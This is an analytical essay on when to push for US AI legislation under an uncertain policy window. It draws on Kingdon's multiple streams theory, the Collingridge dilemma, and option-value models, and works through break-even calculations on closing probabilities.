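# Deciding When to Act on AI Policy When Nobody Knows How Long the Window Will Stay Open

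## What a policy window is and why its closing date matters

A policy window is a limited period in which a government can adopt a given policy more easily than before or after it. In the autumn of 2026, well-placed observers disagreed about whether the United States had one for federal legislation on artificial intelligence (AI). On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote for the AI company OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the window was open for now. A week later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that it was essentially shut until after the November elections. By mid-November, Londono (2026) saw a new opening in the Congress that would convene in January, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

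People who want to shape AI policy have to choose between pushing for a measure now, when they know little about what the technology will do and which rules would help, and waiting until they know more, when the chance to act may have passed. The choice depends heavily on how long the policy window will stay open, which nobody knows.

### How windows open

The idea of a policy window comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examined how subjects come to the attention of the US federal government. Kingdon argued that noticing a problem, working out the options and choosing one are three separate streams of activity that can happen in any order, rather than steps in a fixed sequence. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) sets out his account in detail.

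The problem stream consists of the issues that officials might worry about. They have time for only a fraction of these, and their attention jumps from one to the next. A disaster can draw their attention, but when the agenda is crowded, that attention tends to last only if the disaster confirms a worry that people already had. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and interest-group analysts develop proposals and revise them over a long period until they look technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the public and elected politicians. Kingdon called this process softening. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood, which determine whether people in power have a motive to act.

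A policy window opens when officials are paying attention, a workable proposal exists, and those who could adopt it want to, all at the same time. Hudson's *Policy Windows* recounts Kingdon's comparison with space flight, in which a crew that misses its launch window has to wait until the planets line up again. Cairney and Zahariadis add that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone uses them.

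Many policy windows go to waste because attention can shift within days, while a proposal that a legislature could pass takes far longer to prepare. Anyone who starts drafting when the window opens will probably finish after it has closed. Successful advocates therefore prepare their proposals in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to. Kingdon calls these people policy entrepreneurs.

Some policy windows open on schedule, because elections, budgets and laws due for renewal all create moments when change is easier. The annual US defense bill is one such moment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were trying to use the bill in late 2026 to tighten export controls on AI chips. Windows can also close on schedule. *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* (Shutt, 2026) describes a brief September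 session, after which members would campaign until mid-November. Even a date like that is partly a choice. According to *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026), some House Democrats asked the Speaker to postpone the recess until AI safeguards had passed.

Other windows open without warning, after an accident, a scandal or a surprising election result. In July 2026 two members of the House, one from each party, prepared a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI companies to shut down dangerous models. This was within days of OpenAI's disclosure of a serious cyber incident involving its own models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, another leading AI developer, with a public warning about the technology, and Semafor reported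 that this had prompted some lawmakers to act before Congress returned to Washington.

Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, derived four types of window from Kingdon's book. Routine windows follow fixed procedures, discretionary windows depend on what individual politicians choose to do, spillover windows occur when an issue already under debate draws in a related one, and random windows follow crises. To test whether the timing was regular or due to chance, Howlett counted how often six issues, among them acid rain, nuclear power and capital punishment, came up in the Canadian parliament between 1977 and 1992, and searched the counts for cycles. In parliamentary debates, all six issues showed fairly strong cycles, ranging from about four months to thirty.

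That supports Kingdon's view that windows are far from random, although the measure is a generous one. Mentions show when legislators talk about an issue, and a parliament that sits in sessions will talk about almost anything in cycles. Passing a law is harder, and the window for discussing an issue can be wide open when there is little chance of adopting a policy on it. Kingdon's theory was originally about how issues reach the agenda. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé (2026) treats it as a further question why some policies reach the agenda but never become law.

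The framework is also better at explaining past windows than at predicting the dates of future ones. It identifies the conditions under which a window opens but gives no rate at which open windows close. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, counts 334 journal articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022, but it also reports the complaint that researchers use the framework's terms without agreeing on their definitions.

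### What closes a window for AI policy

Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* summarizes Kingdon's reasons why windows close, which are mostly political. A window can close because people come to believe that someone has fixed the problem or that the effort is going nowhere, because the crisis passes or a key person leaves, or because no single proposal wins enough support. AI policy windows can also close because of commitments that governments and companies have already made, or because the technology itself changes.

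Political change is the most visible of the three causes. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so any AI bill that relied on Republican majorities had only until January to pass. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) called the same result a new opportunity for AI rules. An election can close the window for one policy and open it for another, so it makes little sense to say that "the window" is open without naming the policy. Londono, for instance, hoped for light regulation, reasoning that the president would veto stricter bills.

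Prior commitments work more slowly. People adapt to existing laws, investments and technical standards, and some would lose if these changed. An opinion article, Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026), urged Congress to legislate before conflicting state rules could take root. Each new state law brings its own compliance staff, enforcement office and defenders, which make it harder to pass a federal law that starts from scratch. Lehane was more hopeful, arguing that if states converge on similar safeguards, Congress can write them into federal law. State legislation may therefore narrow the window for a federal law that starts from scratch while widening it for one that adopts safeguards the states already share.

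Technical change closes a window by making a measure useless or impossible to enforce, even if every politician still supports it. Suppose a law requires the few laboratories with the most capable models to monitor how customers use them. The law works as long as nobody else has such models. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open models that anyone can download and run, to approach today's frontier and become broadly available. The law would then still bind the laboratories but no longer control access to the capability. Inspection may also get harder. Nat Purser, of an institute that favors compulsory audits of AI developers, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes more difficult as models grow more powerful.

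Some of the three causes are easier to reverse than others. A party that loses an election can win the next one, and a legislature can repeal a law if it is willing to accept the political consequences, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

Much of the disagreement of autumn 2026 now looks less strange. Everett and Gold were describing the congressional calendar before the elections. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, but he also had in mind a longer period that would end when AI capabilities outran the institutions responsible for governing them. Londono was writing about a different Congress and a lighter kind of law. They could all have been right, because their closing dates had different causes and partly applied to different policies.

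### The Collingridge dilemma

Kingdon's theory explains when a government is able to act, but not whether it would know what to do. The usual starting point for that second question is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge, a British historian of science, observed that to avoid a technology's harms, somebody has to know what they are and somebody has to be able to change the technology. He claimed that these two conditions rarely coincide. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) says that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

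In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson explains why waiting to regulate a technology gives policymakers more knowledge but less control. A young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as companies put it into products and people arrange their lives and businesses around it. That experience shows which controls would be desirable, but it also creates firms, workers and users with an interest in keeping things as they are.

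Officials who delay action to learn more may not get the full benefit of what is learned. Parson cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries and other natural resources, where no one is sure how much exploitation is safe. They argued that political pressure leads decision-makers to interpret this uncertainty optimistically, so overuse continues despite laws meant to prevent it. If something similar holds for AI, evidence that accumulates during a delay will reach officials through people with a stake in a particular interpretation of it.

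Taken literally, the dilemma would imply that no society can control a technology at all, and history contradicts that. Parson describes several ways in which industrial countries have got round it:

- Where a new technology causes harm through a familiar route, regulators can recognize the danger early. Car exhaust is a case in which control came late but did come, and over time the argument for it became easier to win, because the scale of the problem grew and engineers showed that cleaner engines were feasible.
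- In nuclear power and civil aviation, where no one could calculate the risks precisely, operators built in several layers of protection, and almost nobody opposed strict safety in principle.
- When some biologists feared that early experiments in recombining DNA might release dangerous organisms, research paused while experts assessed the risk, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules.

These cases weaken the dilemma, but they apply only partly to AI. Writing well before today's language models, Parson put AI in a group of loosely defined technologies that are especially hard to manage, because a single name covers many different activities and a rule with fixed boundaries is easy to evade. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research ran into this problem when the science developed in ways the wording of their bans didn't cover. Parson also counts cases where control lagged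 and then caught up as successes only if the damage in the meantime stopped short of sudden collapse or irreversible loss. Much of the disagreement about waiting on AI policy is about whether AI will meet that condition. Someone who expects AI's harms to be visible and grow gradually, like those of exhaust fumes, can accept a lag in regulation, but someone who thinks the first serious failure might be beyond repair can't.

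Kingdon's theory describes a series of short openings, and Collingridge's dilemma adds a slow trend across them. Advocates who let one window pass may well get another, but by Collingridge's reasoning, they will then understand the technology better and face stronger opposition from interests that want it left alone.

### The decision in words

An intervention is any effort to bring about, change or stop a policy, such as a bill, a campaign, a grant or a new agency. Its lead time is the time from the start of the effort until it takes effect, which is often longer than people expect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, in December 2025, but it takes effect only in 2027, according to Fox News' *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026). Its lead time therefore includes more than a year after the signing, as well as the earlier drafting and bargaining.

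Lead time has to fit within two limits. The part before adoption must end before the window closes. A campaign that needs twelve months to pass a bill will fail if the window lasts only eight. The full lead time must also end before the harm that the policy is supposed to prevent, so a law can pass within its political window and still come too late. To estimate the second limit, people rely on AI timelines, which are probability distributions over when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. One such level is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

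A decision to act or to wait is irreversible to the degree that nobody can later undo it with reasonable effort. Waiting can be irreversible if a technology spreads beyond the reach of any rule, and a badly designed law can be hard to remove once companies and agencies have organized themselves around it. Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, adds to the risk because a weak federal rule could replace stronger state ones. The size of that risk depends heavily on how long the preemption lasts. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a bipartisan House draft that would displace, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. Three years is a long time in AI, but the states would lose less by giving up their chance to act for a known period than by giving it up permanently.

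An organization may have enough money and influence for only one serious push. It can push now for a measure that rests partly on guesswork, or spend a year or two finding out which guesses were right and then ask for something better. Waiting has value only if the organization might learn something that would change what it asks for. But harm occurs while it waits, and the window may close first. Acting now risks securing a measure that proves to be a mistake and is hard to correct, or using up the political support that a better measure would have needed.

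If the organization knew the window would stay open for ten years, it could take its time studying the question, provided the harm in the meantime was small. If it knew the window would close next month and never reopen, it would have to decide using the evidence it already had. In practice it has only rough probabilities for closing dates between those extremes, and it has to weigh them against what it expects to learn by waiting.

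## What waiting is worth when the decision can be better informed later

Economists use the term "option value" for how much better someone does by keeping a choice open until more evidence arrives than by deciding today. The idea came out of conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve or develop wild land. Preserving it this year leaves both choices for next year, when its value as wild land may be clearer, but developing it can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner should therefore reduce the expected benefit of developing, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

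The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A planner who replaces each uncertain outcome with its average will take irreversible steps too often, because the average leaves out the cases in which the planner would have been glad to still have a choice.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applies the reasoning to business with the example of a factory that costs $1,600 to build, has no resale value and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. With interest at 10%, the expected sales are worth $2,200 today, so building now gives an expected profit of $600. But the company can instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. That plan is worth about $773 today, $173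 more than building now.

In both examples, the choice will still be there next year. Nobody can be sure of that with an AI bill, so decision-makers have to weigh the option value of waiting against the chance that the policy window closes.

### A rule that may turn out to be bad

Suppose an organization has enough influence to get one AI rule adopted, perhaps a requirement that outside auditors test powerful models before release. It thinks there is a 70% chance (p) that the rule is good, in which case adopting it is worth 100 points (B). Otherwise the rule is bad, because the tests miss the real dangers while the paperwork keeps out smaller competitors, and adopting it loses 80 points (L). The points can stand for anything the organization cares about, as long as it uses one scale throughout. Acting now is worth

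pB − (1 − p)L = 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 80 = 46.

Now suppose the organization waits a year, and assume for the moment that the delay costs nothing and that the year reveals whether the rule is good or bad. If the rule is bad, the organization drops it and loses nothing. If the rule is good, the organization pushes for it and succeeds as long as the window is still open. With q as the chance that the window closes during the year, waiting is worth

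(1 − q)pB = 70(1 − q).

If the window were certain to stay open, waiting would be worth 70 points, 24 more than acting now. Those 24 points are the expected loss from adopting a bad rule, which the organization avoids by first finding out whether the rule is bad. Each percentage point of risk that the window closes lowers the value of waiting by 0.7 points.

| Chance that the window closes within the year | Value of waiting | Value of acting now |
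|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 46 |
| 10% | 63 | 46 |
| 20% | 56 | 46 |
| 34% | 46 | 46 |
| 50% | 35 | 46 |

The break-even closing probability, q*, is the value of q at which the two choices are worth the same. Setting (1 − q)pB equal to pB − (1 − p)L and solving for q gives

q* = (1 − p)L / (pB) = 24 / 70, or about 34%.

The numerator is the expected loss that a year of learning avoids, and the denominator is the expected benefit lost if the window closes. An organization should wait if it thinks the chance of the window closing is one in four, but act on what it already knows if it thinks the chance is one in two.

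The answer depends heavily on how confident the organization is in the rule. At 60% confidence, q* is 53%. At 80% it is 20%, and at 90% it is 9%. Below about 44% confidence, acting now does more harm than good on average, so the organization should wait no matter how likely the window is to close.

### When the year is costly or teaches only part of the answer

A year's delay usually does cost something, because the harm that a good rule would have prevented goes on. Suppose a good rule that arrives a year late is worth 90 points instead of 100. Waiting is then worth 63(1 − q), and q* falls from 34% to 27%. In general, if C is the benefit that a good rule loses through the delay,

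q* = [(1 − p)L − pC] / [p(B − C)].

Once C passes about 34 points, waiting is the worse choice even if the window is certain to stay open.

A year of study may also fail to settle the question. Suppose it exposes a bad rule only half the time and otherwise turns up nothing. If the organization finds nothing wrong, its confidence rises from 70% to about 82% and it goes ahead, sometimes with a bad rule. Ignoring the cost of delay, waiting is now worth 58(1 − q), and q* is 21%. If r is the chance that the year exposes a bad rule,

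q* = r(1 − p)L / [pB − (1 − r)(1 − p)L].

If the delay loses 10 points and the study catches only half of bad rules, q* drops to just under 10%. The original 34% overstated the case for waiting because it assumed that a year's delay would do no harm and that the study would catch every bad rule.

A study isn't worth waiting for if none of its possible findings would change the decision. Adopting the rule is better than doing nothing whenever the organization's confidence is above 44%, so a study that could lower its confidence to 50% at worst would only delay its push for the same rule by a year. If political pressure distorts how officials read the evidence, as Parson warned, r is lower for a legislature than for the experts who advise it.

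### Irreversibility on both sides

The loss of 80 points assumes that a bad rule stays in force. If the legislature would instead repeal it after a year, limiting the total loss to 20 points, acting now would be worth 64 points, and q* would fall to about 9%. Finding out beforehand whether a rule is good is therefore worth more when the rule would be hard to repeal.

Failing to act can be just as hard to undo. In the example, a closed window eliminates the whole benefit, although a later window might recover some of it. Harm during the year may also be permanent, which makes C large.

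Climate economists faced this problem earlier. A government that makes power companies replace coal plants commits them to spending they can't recover, which is a reason to wait for better science. But much of the carbon dioxide the plants emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) models both, treating the damage that an early policy avoids as a "sunk benefit" to weigh against its sunk cost. Whether waiting is better depends on the size of each. In the cases Pindyck worked through, greater uncertainty tended to favor waiting, because adopting the policy committed society to its cost for a long time, whereas waiting a little longer added only a little more pollution.

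Charles Kolstad's *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996) adds that the prospect of learning more about the climate is a reason to emit less today only if people might later want to undo past emissions. If they could make up for having emitted too much just by cutting future emissions, they can do that after they have learned more.

Kolstad's condition separates AI measures that can wait from those that can't. A legislature that delays an audit requirement loses little if next year's models are the ones that matter, because it can still apply the requirement to them. But a delayed limit on publishing dangerous models comes too late for any that people have already copied. Pindyck's result depends on harm building up gradually, so it is much less reassuring to someone who expects AI's harms to arrive in a few large jumps.

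### Holding back the technology instead of the rule

Economists who model AI regulation usually treat adopting the technology as the irreversible step. In their models, waiting means using AI less for a while, which in practice would usually require a rule. So the same theory that supports delaying a bill of uncertain merit can also support restricting a technology now if its effects are uncertain.

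Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, but nobody knows at first whether it will. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of striking in every year that it hasn't yet struck, so each year without one makes people more confident that the technology is safe. When a disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

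A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain today exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the current yearly chance of a disaster, times the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, times the value of all the damage and lost output from then on. As years pass without a disaster, the chance of one falls and the gain from switching grows. The safest sectors switch early and the more dangerous ones follow, slowly at first and faster once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

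In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it strikes after 20 years on average. When it strikes, half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Faster improvement slows adoption when potential damage is large, because it makes a late disaster much worse and because a short delay matters less when future output is growing quickly. If the damage would be small compared with the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

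These decades follow from the assumed inputs. If a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, ten quiet years lower the chance that one is coming only from 20% to about 13%. If AI's harms appear within months, people learn much faster and the schedule shortens. The argument about companies' incentives depends less on these inputs. A company that bears only part of the damage will switch to the new technology too early, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until enough safe years have passed.

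The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops that assumption. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The chance that the harm comes to light in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so the planner would find out for certain whether AI is harmful under full use and would learn nothing if no one used it.

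Suppose the planner can withdraw AI once the harm is clear. Let the benefit be 1 and the damage 2, and give the second period 90% of the weight of the first. A planner who couldn't learn would use AI only if the chance of harm were below 50%. A planner who can learn should use it fully even at a 60% chance of harm. The first period then brings an expected loss of 0.2, but there is a 40% chance that AI proves safe and the planner can go on using it, which is worth 0.36. In general, full use pays as long as the chance of harm is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), where δ is the weight on the second period, which here comes to about 66%. (The conference draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoff expression gives a plus.)

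If the planner can't withdraw AI, the experiment may do permanent damage. Gans compares irreversible adoption with reversible adoption, and learning through use with learning in a laboratory, where safety testing can progress without anyone adopting the technology. The table shows how early adoption differs from that of a planner who can't learn. Optimists are planners who would adopt AI on present evidence, and pessimists are those who wouldn't.

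| How the planner learns about harm | AI can be withdrawn | AI can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI widely | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, some pessimists faster |
| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

According to Gans, laboratory tests suit products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. In schools, for instance, AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, or help them in the long run through personal tuition, and a short trial could easily miss the long-run benefit. By that reasoning, laboratory tests can show before release whether a model helps people write malicious code, but not how it will affect a labor market.

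For the organization with the audit rule, this determines r, the chance that a year exposes a bad rule. During a year in which companies hold their models back, the organization can learn a lot if laboratory tests can reveal the harm, but very little if only wide use can.

### When the company knows more than the regulator

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's, the planner knows as much as anybody, but a real regulator knows less than the companies it oversees. The companies also usually want to go further than the regulator would like. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what a regulator should do if it can't tell what a company will learn about the dangers of its own research, or how quickly. They look for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case.

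That rule combines a fixed fee for starting risky research with a hard limit on how far the research may go. Below the limit, the company pays nothing extra to continue, so the rule doesn't distort how the company responds to news. If the company becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. At the limit, the company has to stop regardless of what it believes.

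The limit is meant for a company that is only slightly optimistic. Suppose the only sign of danger would be a rare catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Each month without one makes the company a little more confident, enough to carry on but not enough to satisfy a regulator with the same information. A tax that simply rises with the amount of research can let this continue until the losses are enormous. If the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the limit as its beliefs change.

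Koh and Sanguanmoo returned to the problem in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), which models a company that learns both by scaling up its technology and by letting time pass. Scaling up risks making a dangerous technology permanent, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one. They find the rule that does best in the worst case is a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A company may choose to go slower than the cap so that it can still stop if bad news arrives later, and society also gains from that caution. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only rule of its kind that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

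In both papers, the regulator sets a limit before it knows whether the technology is dangerous, and learns while the limit is in force. That weakens the case for waiting for more evidence before regulating, but only if the regulator can measure how far the technology has advanced, enforce the limit, and change it as its beliefs change. The papers assume it can do all three, but a legislature that passes one AI law in a decade can't keep revising a limit as it learns.

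### Spending the delay on safety research

Waiting can reveal how dangerous a technology is and give researchers time to make it safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a leading AI laboratory should pause model development to do safety research. In Gan's model, a regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed a monthly ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, since a longer delay could let a rival take the lead. The main uncertainty is how much protection a month of safety research provides.

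Under simple assumptions, a month's pause is worth mA − w. Here A is the total danger over the rest of the development period, m is the fraction of that danger that a month of research removes, and w is the danger of keeping the current model in use for another month. A pause reduces overall risk if mA is larger than w.

Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group considers the 18 months between AI fully automating software engineering and AI outperforming top human experts at almost everything, and it puts the chance of catastrophe during that period at 75% if the laboratory goes at full speed. At the start, a pause removes far more danger than it adds, because the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. By about month 16 the reverse is true, because the model in use is already dangerous and there is little left for new knowledge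 to protect.

Stronger models might make safety research more productive, which would be a reason to pause later. Gan shows that waiting is right exactly when the extra protection a later pause gives the remaining period outweighs the protection lost in the meantime plus any extra danger during the pause itself. In the scenario, pausing at once is the best choice or very close to it unless safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learn early on also goes out of date. If both happen, the best time to start the pause is about nine months in, but catastrophe risk is then only three percentage points lower than if the pause had started at once.

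Lowering the total risk doesn't guarantee that the regulator can keep both promises. Without any safety research, the last model in the scenario would be about 57 times as risky as the ceiling allows. At Gan's central estimate of research productivity, closing that gap would take a little over 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The deadline allows 30 months, so if research is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

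One way to keep them is to learn first. The laboratory spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path. Because its total computing power has grown, that path takes a smaller share, and the laboratory puts the rest into more safety research. This works if the starting model already meets the ceiling and what the laboratory learns during and after that year keeps every later model below it. In the scenario, research has to be at least 69% as productive as the central estimate. At that level, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

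Gan chose the central estimate, rather than measuring it, so that a year's pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, the level that the AI Futures Project expects under a particular system of safety rules. The large benefit of pausing early therefore follows partly from that choice, and the condition for pausing is better supported than the percentages. Both the condition and the choice about the audit rule depend on comparing the gain from delay with the loss from it. However, Gan treats the time available as a fixed year, while the organization with the audit rule has only a probability that the window will stay open.

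### Whether to pass AI bills yet

Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025) uses option value to argue against passing AI bills for now. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, he compares a regulator to a company with a real option, which is the right but not the obligation to make an investment. A regulator that holds back today keeps its authority to act later, when it can see where the problems are. In his view, a new regulation's worth depends on its effect on future flexibility as well as its immediate benefits.

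In terms of the formula, Rinehart thinks that hurried laws, especially state laws, have a low chance of being good (p) and a large loss if they are bad (L). He expects regulators to learn a lot by waiting (a high r). He also thinks the cost of delay (C) is small, because the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, as well as consumer protection law and the power to recall products. He does mention one cost of delay, that companies don't know what rules they will face, which helps explain why some of them ask for a federal law.

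Rinehart leaves out q. A financial option has a contractual expiry date, and the right to wait is worth less as that date approaches. A legislature's chance to regulate can also expire, but nobody knows when. Rinehart also argues that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. That would be true only if the warning came while people could still respond to it, and the critics he is answering doubt that it would.

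Advocates of passing a law now reply that waiting won't improve the odds of getting a good one. They think modest measures such as audits and whistleblower protection are very likely to be good, and that if they prove useless, the loss will be small compared with the harm from a serious AI failure. They expect little from another year of study, because the technology is changing so fast that next year's drafters will be just as uncertain about next year's models. They also think delay is harmful and the window is closing, because a law takes years to pass and put into effect while the companies it would govern grow more powerful.

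The advocates also dispute the formula's assumption that the organization will succeed if the window is open. Suppose an attempt to pass the rule has a 40% chance of success. If the chance would be the same in a year, it affects both choices equally and q* stays at 34%. If a year of preparation would raise the chance to 50%, q* rises to 47%. If opponents used the year better and the chance fell to 30%, q* drops to 12%. The advocates doubt that preparation would help much. They argue that companies will oppose a serious bill whenever someone introduces it, and that people become good at lobbying by doing it.

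That is plausible for a first attempt at a modest bill. It is less convincing for an organization that can mount only one serious campaign, because failure can exhaust its allies and teach its opponents how to win. Rinehart argued for waiting in February 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 regulators had already seen some of the problems he wanted them to wait for, including the cyber incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. Anyone who argues for waiting another year has to explain what that year would add.

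Someone who shares Rinehart's doubts might put the chance that the rule is good at 60% and keep the original example's other numbers. This person should then act now only if the chance of the window closing within the year is above the break-even probability of 53%. An advocate might put the chance that the rule is good at 90%, the loss from a bad rule at 40 points and the loss from delay at 10, and expect a year of study to catch only half of bad rules. Acting now is then worth 86 points, and waiting is worth only 79 even if the window is certain to stay open. The two could agree that the window has a 30% chance of closing and still reach opposite conclusions. A better estimate of the closing date would mostly help people whose other numbers fall in between.

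## How an uncertain closing date changes the choice

The organization with the audit rule could act only today or a year from today, so it needed to know only the chance that the window would close within the year. In a real campaign, an organization could also start in six months or in three years, and the measures it is considering take different lengths of time to pass. To compare such plans, it needs a probability for each possible closing date. Two organizations that agree on the most likely closing date can still have good reasons to choose differently.

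### A window that can close at any time

The simplest assumption is that an open window has the same chance of closing next month whether it opened last week or five years ago. The closing hazard, λ, is the rate per year at which the window closes, and the chance that it is still open after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. With a hazard of 0.5 per year, a window has a 61% chance of lasting one year and a 37% chance of lasting two. Its chance of closing in the first year is 39% rather than 50%, because the rate applies only to windows that are still open, and fewer of those remain as the year goes on. The average time until closing is 1/λ years, or two years in this example.

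For the audit rule, the break-even closing probability of 34% corresponds to a hazard of 0.42 per year, or an average window of about 2.4 years. If the organization expects windows like this one to last longer than that on average, it should wait.

A more general rule gives the same figure. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares decisions about waiting across biology, economics and machine learning, such as when an animal should start to breed and when a worker should retire. In each case the best policy is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and to act once the two rates are equal. The discount rate includes any hazard that could stop someone from collecting the reward. A year of study raises the value of the audit rule from 46 points to 70, which is continuous growth of 42% a year, so waiting is better as long as the hazard is below 0.42.

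Their rule also determines how long to wait. Suppose each year of study exposes half of the bad rules that earlier study missed. If the window is still open, the plan is worth 58 points after one year, 64 after two and 67 after three, so it grows by 23%, then 10%, then 5%. At a hazard of 0.15, the organization should wait one year. When the chance that the window closes is included, acting now is worth 46 points, acting after one year 50, and after two years 47.

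Economists have worked out how a disappearing opportunity affects when a firm should invest. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, consider a firm that can choose when to pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost for a project whose value changes unpredictably. The firm does best to invest when the project's benefits first reach a certain multiple of its cost. In the published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986) report that this multiple is two under reasonable assumptions, so a firm that invests as soon as benefits exceed costs is moving much too early.

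They then let the project's value drop to zero at a random moment, as when a rival brings out a better product while an inventor hesitates. If such events occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that the firm can still invest at time t is e^(−λt). Discounting at a rate ρ multiplies the present value of money received at time t by e^(−ρt). The product of these two factors is e^(−(ρ+λ)t), so a firm that might lose its opportunity should behave as if the opportunity would last forever but the discount rate were ρ + λ. Nishihara gives a short proof in *Evaluating the occurrence and disappearance of real options*, and includes new regulations, political changes and moves by rivals among the events that can end an opportunity.

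Suppose the discount rate is 4% and the payout rate is also 4%. The payout rate is the yearly return that the firm gives up by not yet having the project, and when it equals the discount rate, the project's value has no trend up or down. Let volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in that value, be 20%. If the firm invests when benefits reach C times the cost, then the right to invest in a project that would only break even today is worth

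(C − 1) / C^β

for each dollar of cost. A higher C brings a larger profit but takes longer to reach, and β measures how heavily that longer wait counts. It solves

½ × 0.2² × β(β − 1) = 0.04 + λ, or β(β − 1) = 2 + 50λ.

The best choice of C is β/(β − 1). With no risk of closing, β is 2 and the firm should wait for a ratio of 2. At a hazard of 0.1, β(β − 1) is 7, so β is about 3.19 and the ratio falls to 1.46. At a hazard of 0.5, β is about 5.72 and the ratio is 1.21. The table also includes the ratios for a project whose value is twice as volatile.

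| Closing hazard | Average time until closing | Ratio needed at 20% volatility | Ratio needed at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never closes | 2.00 | 3.73 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 1.46 | 2.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 1.21 | 1.47 |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1.15 | 1.32 |

Even a small risk that the window will close greatly reduces the safety margin needed before acting. At 20% volatility, a window that lasts ten years on average justifies less than half the safety margin that a permanent one would. Shortening the average from ten years to two lowers the required ratio by less than moving from a permanent window to a ten-year one does. Some margin is still justified when the window lasts only a year on average, and it is larger when the project's value is harder to predict.

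The ratios don't apply directly to a bill, because they depend on how quickly the firm learns. In McDonald and Siegel's model, news arrives gradually and never settles the question. With the audit rule, the organization learns the answer within a year, so it should act now only if the expected benefit is more than 1/q times the expected loss, which is ten times when the closing probability q is 10%. An organization that expects a decisive test next year should therefore require a much higher ratio of benefit to loss before acting than one that expects another year of ambiguous news.

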